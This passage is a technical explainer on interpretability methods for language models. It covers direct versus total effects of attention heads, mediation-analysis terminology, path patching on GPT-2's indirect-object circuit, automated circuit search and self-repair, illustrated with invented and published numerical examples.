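This method can find heads whose contribution to the logits is small or zero. A head that marks a trigger in place adds nothing to the final score, but it may account for most of a "harm" direction a few layers later. The projection only measures the head's effect on that direction. To find out whether the direction changes the output, an experimenter has to vary its strength and observe the output.

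### An early head, a late head and an MLP

A small invented example shows how far direct and total effects can diverge. Without the trigger, a model gives the triggered output a logit difference of −1, so it produces the default. With the trigger, three components change what they write:

- An early head D detects the concept. It adds 0.1 to the score itself.
- A late head W reads what D wrote and adds 2.0. If D has written nothing, W adds nothing.
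- A later MLP responds to W by subtracting 0.5.

The triggered score is $-1 + 0.1 + 2.0 - 0.5 = 0.6$, and the model switches to the triggered output.

Suppose the experimenter now replaces D's output with its value from the prompt without the trigger. This removes D's own contribution of 0.1 and leaves W with nothing to read and the MLP with nothing to respond to. The score falls from 0.6 to −1, so D's total effect is 1.6. If the experimenter also holds W and the MLP at their clean values, the score falls only to 0.5, so D's direct effect is 0.1.

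For W, the same replacement removes 2.0 from the score but also removes the MLP's response of −0.5. The score falls to −0.9, so W has a direct effect of 2.0 and a total effect of 1.5. The table also includes the MLP and gives the bypass effect for each component.

| Component | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect | Bypass effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head D | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Head W | 2.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
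| MLP | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 2.1 |

Ranking the heads by direct effect finds W but misses D, which detects the concept and without which the trigger does nothing. In a real model with hundreds of heads, many would have direct effects of around 0.1 for reasons unrelated to the trigger, so D wouldn't stand out. Ranking by total effect finds both heads but gives them almost equal scores, so it can't show that D detects the concept and W produces the response. Using both measurements can distinguish these roles, because a large total effect with a small direct effect suggests that a head works through others, while a large direct effect suggests that it writes the response itself.

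The direct effects add up to 1.6, which is the whole change in score from −1 to 0.6. This holds in general, as long as the scale is frozen and the sum includes the MLPs and the token vector, because the score is a sum of direct contributions. Total effects don't add up in this way. Those of D and W alone come to 3.1, because most of the influence passes through both heads and is counted twice. Total effects of 1.6 and 1.5 therefore don't show that each head is responsible for about half of the behaviour.

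The pattern of D and W also appears in a real model. McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of each attention layer in turn, using 1,209 factual prompts. Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect. The effect of very late layers was almost entirely direct, because few layers come after them. These results concern whole layers and the recall of facts, so they don't identify particular heads, but they suggest that a search by direct effect alone will be biased towards late layers. The same bias may affect *HydraHead*, which maps how much each head contributes to the logit of the correct answer when a model retrieves something from a long text. The heads that stand out on this map are mostly in the deeper layers. An early head that marks the relevant passage for later heads to copy would barely show up.

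In the example, W and the MLP respond to D in the simplest possible way. In real models, later components sometimes make up for a missing head (self-repair), and a head's effect can depend on what the rest of the model is doing (an interaction effect).

### Two meanings of "direct"

The terms "direct", "indirect" and "total" come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics, where they mean something different. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) uses the example of a drug that gives some patients a headache. These patients take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. The drug is the cause, recovery is the outcome, and aspirin is a mediator, which means it lies on a path from the cause to the outcome.

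Pearl's natural direct effect compares each patient's recovery with and without the drug, while they take as much aspirin as they would without it. For the natural indirect effect, a doctor withholds the drug but gives each patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken with it, so any change in recovery must be due to the aspirin. Both effects are hard to measure in human patients, because they require knowing how the same person would behave with and without treatment. An experimenter can avoid this problem with a language model by running it on both prompts and combining activations from the two runs.

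For a trigger, the prompt corresponds to the drug and a head's output to the aspirin. The natural direct effect is then the part of the trigger's effect that doesn't pass through the head, which is the bypass effect defined above. In circuit research, which traces a behaviour through particular components, the head itself is the cause, and its direct effect is what it writes straight to the logits. The two meanings are nearly opposite. In the invented example, the "direct effect" for W is 0.1 in mediation analysis and 2.0 in circuit research.

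The next table lists the main quantities under both sets of names, with their values for W.

| Quantity | Mediation analysis (the prompt is the cause) | Circuit research (the head is the cause) | Value for W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole change from default to triggered score | Total effect | Gap between clean and corrupted runs | 1.6 |
| Part that passes through W | Natural indirect effect | Total effect of W | 1.5 |
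| Part that avoids W | Natural direct effect | Bypass effect | 0.1 |
| Part that W writes to the logits itself | One path-specific effect | Direct effect of W | 2.0 |
| Part that goes from W through the MLP | Another path-specific effect | Indirect effect of W | −0.5 |

Pearl uses "path-specific effect" to mean an effect that travels along a chosen set of paths. Path patching applies this idea to transformers by measuring the effect along one path between components at a time.

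The second row of the table can be confirmed from the formulas. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, define the natural indirect effect as the outcome under treatment minus the outcome under treatment with the mediator at its untreated level. In the notation used here, this is

$$NIE = Y(1, o_1) - Y(1, o_0)$$

This expression is the same as the one for the head's total effect, which noising measures. So if a mediation study measures a head's "indirect effect" this way, a circuit study would call the same number the head's total effect.

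The match depends on a naming convention that Vaidvanathan and colleagues take from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. Pearl's own natural indirect effect, which VanderWeele calls the pure indirect effect, starts from the untreated patient. For a head it is $Y(0, o_1) - Y(0, o_0)$, which denoising measures. For W, denoising raises the score from −1 to 0.5, so both versions of the indirect effect are 1.5.

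They can also differ completely. In an example from Pearl, a patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the drug works only when aspirin is present. Treating this patient without aspirin achieves nothing, so the natural direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone has no effect on the disease, Pearl's natural indirect effect is also zero, although the patient recovers when treated. Under VanderWeele's convention, the indirect effect is the whole recovery, because withholding aspirin from the treated patient removes all the benefit. The same would be true of a head whose output later components can use only together with other information from the trigger. Denoising the head would have no effect, but noising it would eliminate the triggered behaviour.

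*HydraHead* (2026) calls plain activation patching a measure of direct effect and describes replacing one head's activation while all other components stay at their clean values. Taken literally, this would give the direct effect as circuit research defines it, which is 0.1 for head D, whereas ordinary activation patching gives the total effect, 1.6. Because usage varies, a reader interpreting a published "direct effect" needs to know whether the cause is the prompt or the head, and whether the later components were free to respond.

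### Gender bias in GPT-2

Causal mediation analysis reached language models through a study of gender bias. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, began with prompts such as "The nurse said that". GPT-2 gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. When they changed "nurse" to "man", "she" fell to 2.4% and "he" rose to 31.5%. Their measure of behaviour was the probability of the less stereotypical word divided by that of the more stereotypical one, here "he" divided by "she". It rose from about 0.14 to 13.1. They expressed the total effect as a proportional change:

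$$\frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 92.6$$

Combining 17 sentence templates with 169 professions gave 2,873 prompts of this kind. The average total effect in GPT-2 Small was 112.3, compared with 0.12 in a model of the same design with random weights, so the bias comes from training.

Vig and colleagues used these prompts to study single entries of the model's vectors, which they call neurons. For attention heads, they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" fits the nurse, and "was screaming" fits the farmer. If the model associates nurses with women, changing "she" to "he" should make it more likely to connect the pronoun with the farmer. The trigger is the gender of the pronoun, and the behaviour is the choice of continuation.

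To measure one head's indirect effect, they ran the sentence with "she" but gave the head the attention weights it had in the sentence with "he". This is Pearl's version, with the original sentence as the baseline. They replaced only the attention weights, so the head still copied information from the original sentence, but from different positions. The measurement therefore isolates the effect of where the head attends. If switching from "she" to "he" also changes the vectors that the head copies, that change counts towards the direct effect.

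Changing 10 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads was enough to match the effect of changing all of them. The first six heads that the selection procedure chose were in layers 4 and 5 of 12. The conference version of the study, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, lists the ten heads with the largest individual effects, all in layers 4 to 7. In the example sentence, one of these ten heads attends to the nurse, another to the words just after "nurse", and a third to the farmer.

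Although 10 heads match the effect of all 144, the other 134 are not necessarily inactive. Many heads reduced the effect when the researchers changed them, so the full set includes contributions that cancel. The sample was also small and selected. Vig and colleagues dropped sentences in which the pronoun had a negative effect, and then the weakest quarter of the rest, which left 87 of 160 for GPT-2 Small. The average total effect was 0.25 on those 87 and 0.12 on all 160. The effect was concentrated in a few middle-layer heads in every size of GPT-2 they tested, and in two other models that predict text from left to right. Results were mixed for BERT and similar models, which fill in missing words.

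When Vig and colleagues changed all heads together, the direct and indirect effects added up to approximately the total effect. They had not expected this, since the two are guaranteed to add up to the total only in a linear model. The sum of the effects of single heads differed from the effect of changing all heads at once by only 0.7% to 11.3%, depending on the model, so they concluded that the heads work mostly independently. For neurons in GPT-2 Small, however, the separate effects added up to only 4.0, while changing all neurons together had an effect of 112.3. The researchers took this as evidence that neurons reinforce one another.

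The choice of measure could explain much of this contrast. A ratio of two probabilities is the exponential of their logit difference, so contributions that add in the logits multiply in the ratio. An increase of 112.3 multiplies the ratio by about 113, which adds 4.7 to the logit difference. If thousands of neurons each added a tiny part of that 4.7, without reinforcing one another, their separate proportional effects would also sum to about 4.7, close to the 4.0 in the study. For heads, the total effect was only 0.25, and at that size a proportional change and a change in the logits are almost the same. The comparison is rough because the published figures are averages over many prompts. Vig and colleagues also state that their results hold for other measures of bias. The difference between the two scales is still a good reason to use the logit difference when adding up the effects of components.

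In circuit research terms, the study measured the total effects of heads, restricted to changes in attention. It did not separate what a head writes to the logits from what later components do with its output. A head in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small has six more layers after it, so it could resemble D or W in the invented example, or a mixture of the two.

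## Path patching, or measuring one route at a time

Activation patching measures a head's total effect, but it does not show which later components used the head's output. Path patching does, because it changes only what one component (the sender) contributes to the input of another (the receiver). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) introduced the technique to find out how GPT-2 Small continues a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

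The model should answer "Mary", the indirect object, and not "John", the subject. Over 100,000 generated sentences of this kind, the indirect object's logit was 3.56 higher than the subject's on average, and it was the higher of the two in 99.3% of the sentences. Both names appear in the sentence, so the model has to use the fact that "John" appears twice. The repetition works like a concept trigger because it has the same effect whichever name is repeated. For the corrupted prompts, Wang and colleagues replaced the names with three unrelated ones, so no name occurs twice.

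### The procedure

To measure the route from a sender to a receiver, the experimenter takes these steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and on the corrupted prompt, and store the activations from both runs.
2. Start another run on the clean prompt. Give the sender its corrupted output and hold every other head at its clean output.
3. Record the input that the receiver gets in this run. It differs from the clean input only because of what the sender wrote.
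4. Start a fresh run on the clean prompt, with the sender back at its clean output. Insert the recorded input at the receiver and let everything after it recompute.
5. Subtract the new logit difference from that of the clean run, and average the result over many pairs of prompts.

The procedure takes four runs for each prompt pair, although the experimenter can reuse the first two for every sender and receiver. If $\tilde r$ is the recorded input, the effect of the route from head $h$ to receiver $r$ is

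$$PE_{h \to r} = LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{clean, with } r \text{ reading } \tilde r}$$

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks any route from the sender to the receiver that passes through a third head. Routes after the receiver stay open, so the result includes the effect of the link between the two heads on everything downstream of the receiver.

The receiver determines which effect path patching measures. If the receiver is the final residual stream at the last position, only the normalisation and the unembedding remain, so the result is the sender's direct effect on the logits. If the receiver is a later head, the result is one part of the sender's indirect effect. The experimenter then also has to choose that head's query, key or value input, which correspond to the three types of composition. Path patching measures how much a link matters on actual prompts, which the composition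 score of Elhage and colleagues does not.

Some recent studies use a looser version of path patching. In *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) corrupt one head in a clean run, record a later head's changed activation, and insert that activation into a second clean run. Their formula does not hold the other heads fixed, so a high score between two heads could come from an effect that passes through a third. The score also does not show whether the signal reached the later head through its query, key or value.

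### Frozen or recomputed MLPs

Step 2 holds the other heads fixed but leaves open what happens to the MLPs. If the experimenter freezes them too, along with the scale $\sigma$, the direct effect is $(o_1 - o_0)\cdot w/\sigma$, the same as the change in direct logit attribution. If the MLPs recompute, they respond to the sender's new output, and the result includes their response:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\Big[(o_1 - o_0) + \sum_l \big(m^l_1 - \tilde m^l\big)\Big]\cdot w$$

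Here $m^l_1$ is the clean output of the MLP in layer $l$, and $\tilde m^l$ is its output after the change. For head W in the earlier invented example, freezing the MLP gives a direct effect of 2.0 and recomputing it gives 1.5.

Wang and colleagues recompute both the MLPs and the normalisation. They call a head's effect "direct" if it does not pass through another head, even if it passes through several MLPs. A head whose output favours "Mary" only after an MLP has transformed it would therefore have a direct effect by their definition but almost none by direct logit attribution. The two measures could differ greatly in GPT-2 Small, where removing any single MLP after the first had little effect on the task, but removing all of them after the first brought the logit difference down to −1.1.

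In *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) describe a version of path patching that tests a claim about a whole set of paths from the input to the output. The experimenter chooses which paths to treat as important and feeds them the clean prompt, while all the others get the corrupted prompt. Since one component can lie on both kinds of path, the method treats the model as if it had a separate copy of the component for each path. The experimenter can therefore give one prompt to the route from a head through an MLP to the logits and another to the route straight from the head to the logits. The effect measured this way is a version of Pearl's path-specific effect.

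In one experiment on GPT-2, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave the corrupted prompt to every path through a chosen head and the clean prompt to all other paths. This is the same as noising the head, so it measures the head's total effect. To know which effect a path patching study measured, a reader therefore needs to know the receiver and what the experimenter held fixed.

### Tracing the indirect-object circuit backwards

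Wang and colleagues started at the logits, with the final residual stream as the receiver and each head in turn as the sender. Only a few heads in the last layers had large direct effects. Three of them, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, favoured the indirect object. (9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.) From the last position, these heads put an average of 59% of their attention on "Mary". To check whether they copy names in general, the researchers took the residual stream at a name and multiplied it by the head's OV matrix and the unembedding. The same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these three heads name movers. Two others, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to names but lower the names' scores, so the researchers called them negative name movers.

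A head that copies names could just as well copy "John", so something must direct the name movers to "Mary". The researchers next used the name movers' queries at the last position as the receivers. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 had a large effect through these queries. Patching all four along this route made the name movers attend less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". The researchers called these four heads S-inhibition heads, where S stands for subject.

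The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John". Their outputs could steer the name movers away from the name "John" or away from the position where "John" first appears. Wang and colleagues tested the two separately by patching in the heads' outputs from altered sentences, and found that both signals matter but position matters more. The logit difference was 3.55 with the normal outputs. It fell to 1.77 when only the name was wrong, to −0.99 when only the position was wrong, and to −3.16 when both were wrong. In that last case, the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had originally favoured "Mary".

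The next receivers were the S-inhibition heads' values at the second "John". Two heads that affect these values, the duplicate-token heads, attend from the second "John" to the first. Two others, the induction heads, attend to "went", the word after the first "John". The induction heads depend on two previous-token heads, which change the keys at "went" to mark it as the word that follows "John". To check that the position signal starts with the duplicate-token and induction heads, the researchers patched in these heads' outputs from sentences with a different position signal. The resulting drop in logit difference was at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Outputs from sentences with a different name in the same position produced less than 8% of that drop.

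The complete circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. To measure how much each class matters, Wang and colleagues removed all the heads outside the circuit by mean ablation and then removed one class at a time. The last column of the table gives the logit difference that remained.

| Class | Heads | Position where they act | Main route to the answer | Logit difference without the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
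| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Last | Straight to the logits | 2.11 |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Last | Straight to the logits, lowering the answer | 4.07 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Last | Name movers' queries | 0.24 |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | S-inhibition heads' values and keys | 0.60 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | S-inhibition heads' values and keys | 0.97 |
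| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | Induction heads' keys | 1.31 |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Last | Straight to the logits, mostly after the name movers are gone | Not tested as a separate class |

The study's main text gives the intact circuit a score of about 3.1, but the appendix that reports these removals implies 2.62. The differences between the classes are large enough to hold despite this discrepancy, but the exact drops may be inaccurate.

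The S-inhibition heads have a large total effect, since removing them nearly eliminates the behaviour, but their direct effect is so small that they barely stood out in the search for direct effects. The duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads act at earlier positions, so what they write there has no direct effect, yet removing any one of these classes at least halves the circuit's score. The name movers have the largest direct effects of any class, but the circuit still scores 2.11 without them.

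### How the backup heads were found

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers while checking whether they had missed any copies of the name movers. They removed all three name movers from the full model at once and expected the task to fail, but the logit difference dropped by only 5%. They repeated the search for direct effects with the name movers removed. Heads that had contributed little before now contributed the most, and head 10.7, one of the negative name movers, now pushed towards the right answer. For the backup class, the researchers selected eight heads that were not in any other class and had an effect of more than 2%.

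Before the removal, four of the eight heads resembled the name movers, two copied both names equally, and the other two attended mainly to the subject. The 2% cut-off was arbitrary, so the list could easily have been a little longer or shorter. A single round of path patching would have missed these heads, because their direct effects are small while the name movers are working.

The circuit keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference, but a smaller version without the backup and negative heads comes closer to the full model's score. A good match therefore doesn't show that a circuit is complete. A harder test is to remove the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compare their scores. For most sets of heads, the scores stayed close. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the worst sets, they found some where the scores differed by up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original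 logit difference. The full model must have ways to do the task that the 26-head circuit lacks.

The circuit helped the researchers predict a failure. If the model relies on repetition to rule out a name, repeating "Mary" should confuse it. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" once more instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

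### Testing a standard explanation of induction

The previous-token and induction heads in this circuit also appear in an older explanation of how models continue repeated text. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested how much of this behaviour the explanation accounts for in a two-layer model with attention heads but no MLPs. The simplest version of the explanation uses only three kinds of path into an induction head: the current token supplies the query, a previous-token head supplies the key, and the attended token supplies the value.

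They kept these paths on the original text and fed unrelated text to all the other paths through two induction heads. They scored the result by how closely it reproduced the model's loss at each token, with 0% for the claim that the two heads don't matter and 100% for a perfect match. The simple explanation scored 28.2%. Adding paths that carry a token's own information through the first-layer heads raised the score to 48.6%, and adding a context of up to three tokens to match longer repeats raised it to 55.2%.

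To find what their reduced model was missing, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked at the tokens where it did worst. Many were names that had appeared earlier in the text. One of the two heads also seemed to raise the score of any earlier word that was likely to come up again, whether or not the words before it matched. Adding paths for this behaviour raised the reduced model's score to 73.5%. Measuring only the link from a previous-token head to an induction head would have confirmed that the link exists, but would not have shown how much else the induction heads use.

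### A circuit that keeps track of boxes

Researchers now apply the same backward search to much larger models. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied prompts that list the contents of seven boxes, change them with instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1", and end with "Box 1 contains the". In CodeLlama-13B, an open model for writing code, path patching led them to four groups of heads:

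- **Group A** acts at the last position in later layers. It attends to the right object and raises its logit.
- **Group B** acts at the last position in middle layers. It attends to the box number in the final question and tells group A the position of the object.
- **Group C** acts at that box number. It attends to the earlier mention of the same box and sends position information to group B.
- **Group D** acts at the earlier mention, in early layers. It attends to the phrase that describes the box and passes the object's position to group C.

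Group A resembles the name movers, and group B guides it much as the S-inhibition heads guide the name movers. In both circuits, the guiding signal is mainly a position rather than the word the model will produce.

Tang and colleagues traced this chain separately for objects in the opening list and objects that a "Put" instruction adds later. The two circuits shared a fair number of heads in groups A and B but few in C and D. To test whether different heads do the same job, the researchers exchanged heads between the circuits one group at a time. Accuracy was highest after they exchanged group D, even though the circuits shared few heads in that group. Finding different heads for two versions of a trigger therefore wouldn't be enough to show that the model uses different mechanisms for them.

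The score they used to select heads is the change in the log probability of the right object divided by the original log probability. Prompts on which the model is nearly certain could dominate an average of these scores, because their original log probability is so close to zero. A patch that lowers the probability from 50% to 25% scores 1, while one that lowers it from 99% to 90% scores about 9.5. A logit difference avoids this problem.

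### Searching for paths automatically

The backward search requires judgement at every step, and searching every path is infeasible. In GPT-2 Small, a path from the input to the logits can pass through one of the 12 heads in each of the 12 layers or skip the layer. This gives $13^{12}$ paths, or about 23 trillion, before counting MLPs, token positions or the three inputs of each head. There are far fewer single links between heads, but a model with 32 layers of 32 heads still has about half a million pairs of heads in different layers.

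Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, score complete paths and use a threshold to limit the search. For a path that runs from $a$ through $b$ and $c$ to the logits, they calculate how the output of $a$ changes when it gets the corrupted input $x'_a$, and then pass only this change along:

$$\Delta_a = f_a(x'_a) - f_a(x_a), \quad \Delta_b = f_b(x_b + \Delta_a) - f_b(x_b), \quad \Delta_c = f_c(x_c + \Delta_b) - f_c(x_c)$$

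Here $f$ is the function a component computes and $x$ is its clean input. The method adds $\Delta_c$ to the final residual stream and measures the change in the logits. Standard path patching lets the receiver's change spread through the rest of the model, whereas this method follows it along a single route to the end.

The search begins at the logits and extends a path backwards only if the part found so far has a large enough effect. Brunello and colleagues assume that a complete path never matters more than its last part. This assumption could fail when two earlier heads push the same late head in opposite directions. Their effects would cancel in the score of the shared last part, and the search would drop both paths.

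On the indirect-object task, the method found 97.5% of the heads and other components in the published circuit but only 47.6% of the links between them. These figures don't count anything extra the search included, so they don't measure its precision. The method did well on a public benchmark for the same task in GPT-2 Small, with a distance of 0.02 from the full model's behaviour, where zero is ideal. On the newer Qwen-2.5, the distance was 0.57, not much better than the 0.72 for a random circuit. Brunello and colleagues suspect that their search covered too few paths in a model with more layers.

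Other methods avoid patching. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, object that patching needs a set of corrupted prompts, can miss alternative routes and may cause later components to compensate. They used singular value decomposition to split each head's QK matrix in GPT-2 Small into 64 parts. An attention score usually depended on 20 parts or fewer, and often on two or three. An earlier head that writes along the directions of those parts is a likely source of the signal behind the score.

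*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) describes UNPACK, which also needs only one ordinary run. UNPACK starts with each component's contribution to the answer and divides the credit among the earlier components that supplied its input, until all the credit reaches the input tokens. It labels each step through a head as query, key or value. When Chen and colleagues traced the name movers' queries, S-inhibition heads were among the strongest sources every time, with a median rank of first among attention heads. They recovered the other two main links of the circuit in at least 95% of traces. However, they had to specify in advance whether to examine the query, key or value. Without this filter, MLPs and early heads scored highly because so many paths run through them.

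UNPACK and path patching give different results for one link. In UNPACK, duplicate-token heads are the strongest source of the induction heads' queries. Using path patching, Wang and colleagues had looked for heads that affect those queries and found no significant effect. Both results could be right, because UNPACK estimates how much a component contributes in one run, while path patching measures how much the answer changes when that contribution is replaced with its value from another prompt. A contribution can be large even if replacing it has little effect on the answer.

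### Dependence on the corrupted prompt and token position

The choice of corrupted prompt can change which heads seem to matter. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small the start of a numerical range, such as "The organization estimates that 40-", which the model continued with a number 88.1% of the time. Adding noise to the number in the input of head 5.6 lowered this rate to 82.5%, while replacing it there with a different number left the rate at 88.0%. The head may help the model recognise that the text contains a number. Swapping one number for another would not reveal that role, because both prompts contain a number.

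The corrupted prompts for the indirect-object task change the repetition, but they also replace "Mary" and "John", so the patched name movers copy names that were not in the original sentence. The name movers' direct effect therefore includes the loss of the name as well as the loss of the signal to choose it. A prompt that kept "Mary" and the first "John" and changed only the second "John" would isolate the repetition better.

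A head can also matter at one position and not at another. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, examined edge attribution patching, a common shortcut that uses gradients to estimate the effect of every link instead of patching each one. Most versions add up a link's scores over all positions, so a positive effect at one word can cancel a negative effect at another. On the indirect-object task, this cancellation changed 17.1% of the links in the top 1%, while using the same scoring on different samples of prompts changed 3.9%. Adding up scores can also rank a link with many small effects above a link with one large effect at a single word, which changed the top links by a similar amount.

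Haklay and colleagues scored each position separately. On prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where the model has to continue with a later year, the resulting circuits matched the model about as well as circuits found without separating positions, and used far fewer links. When prompts differ in length, their method first labels spans by role, so "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another are both labelled as the subject. Concept triggers need a similar step, because the same concept can take one word in one prompt and a whole sentence in another.

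## Why direct and total effects disagree

A helpful head's total effect is often much smaller than its direct effect, even though removing the head takes away its own contribution to the logits and perhaps also later contributions that depended on it. One reason is self-repair, in which later components make up for part of the loss. A head's effect can also depend on the state of the rest of the model, in which case noising and denoising give different results.

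### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues ran into this problem in 2023 while trying to automate ablation experiments. On the factual prompts described earlier, they compared each layer's direct and total effects on the score of the model's most likely next word. The replacement outputs came from 15 other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger than the total effect.

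To find out why, McGrath and colleagues remeasured the direct effect of every later layer after each replacement. In one example, when they replaced attention layer 18 of 32, the contribution of attention layer 20 grew substantially, while the other attention layers contributed almost the same as before. Some later MLPs also lowered the likely word's score less than they had before. The researchers called the growth in later attention layers the Hydra effect, after the monster in Greek myth that grows new heads when one is cut off.

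In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. They were also quite regular, and at layer 23 a linear fit on the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the later response across prompts. Almost all of that response came from MLPs, though later attention layers contributed more when an earlier layer was replaced.

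Wang and colleagues, who found the backup name movers in GPT-2 Small, suspected that dropout caused the backup behaviour. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, so it could reward a model for having spare components. However, McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout. They conjecture that training may sometimes break a component by accident, which would have a similar effect.

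### Measuring self-repair for a single head

Replacing a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore tested single heads on ordinary text. Their main experiment used Pythia-1B, an open model, and 1 million tokens from the dataset that its developers had trained it on. For each token, they recorded a head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token. They then replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured how much the logit changed. They define

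$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE_{\text{head}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the value after the replacement minus the value before it. In their example, a head contributes 0.5 to the correct logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

The two changes are the head's total and direct effects with their signs reversed, so the definition can also be written as

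$$\text{self-repair} = DE - TE = -IE$$

Self-repair is an indirect effect that opposes the head's direct effect. In the earlier invented example, head W has a direct effect of 2.0 and a total effect of 1.5, so its self-repair is 0.5. Head D's figure is −1.5, because the later components do worse without it. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and do not count it as self-repair.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, in models of several sizes and families. A typical head has a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens, so the comparison across models used the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was highest. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the correct token scored higher without the head. For one head in Pythia-410M, the direct effect on a token was almost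 no help in predicting how removing the head would change the correct token's score. The regularity that McGrath and colleagues found for whole layers therefore doesn't hold for single heads on general text.

Rushing and Nanda think that circuit searches can usually tolerate this. A few components tend to matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out when the measured effect is only a fraction of the true one. But whether a search includes a head near the cut-off may depend on how much repair that head receives.

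### Where the compensation comes from

Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation. If its scale changes from $S$ to $S'$ when the experimenter removes a head, and nothing else responds, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE_{\text{head}}$$

A head with a high direct effect tends to write in the same direction as other components that predict the same token. Removing it shortens the final vector, so $S'$ is smaller than $S$ and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the correct logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. Rescaling adds 0.30 to the logit (15 × 0.02) and removing the head subtracts 0.51 (0.5 × 1.02). The logit falls by only 0.21, so a 2% change of scale hides more than half of the head's contribution.

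Rushing and Nanda could observe this mechanism by itself in Pythia models, which run each layer's attention and MLP in parallel, so no attention or MLP comes after a head in the last layer. Self-repair still occurred when they ablated these heads. Zero ablation changed the normalisation scale most. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, replacing the output with zeros could raise the correct token's logit on tokens where the head had a positive direct effect. On average, across many layers, normalisation made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda consider this figure rough, because they had to cap the percentage for each token between 0 and 100 to get a usable average.

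The problem should be smaller for studies that use a logit difference. The first term in the formula is proportional to the measured quantity, and a difference between two logits is usually smaller than a single high logit. With a logit difference of 3, the same 2% change of scale would add 0.06 instead of 0.30.

A second source of disagreement is erasure, in which a later component partly cancels what an earlier one wrote. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later MLP responds by subtracting $0.7x$, removing the head also removes the subtraction. The head's direct effect is $x$, but removing it lowers the logit by only $0.3x$. The MLP that subtracts 0.5 in response to W is an example.

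Rushing and Nanda traced erasure to individual neurons in the last MLP layer. That layer has 11,008 neurons in Llama-7B, and the most responsive one made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. The neurons involved differed from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons also responded slightly, in directions that mostly cancelled out.

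Attention heads can also perform erasure. In 2023, McDougall and colleagues described a head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the score of whatever token the model is predicting, a behaviour they called copy suppression. When an experimenter removes the heads that promote a token, a head of this kind has less to suppress, and the token's score partly recovers. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) tracks this process in Pythia-410M by removing, one at a time, ten retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier in the text. Copy suppression weakened as more heads were removed and had almost disappeared by the tenth.

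Backup heads contribute more to the answer after other heads are removed. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this in the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 Small. When they removed the three name movers, the combined direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. When they removed the name movers again but held the eight backups at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response helps cause the repair. Normalisation can't explain most of the growth in the backups' importance, since about 80% of it remained when Gong and colleagues held the normalisation scales fixed.

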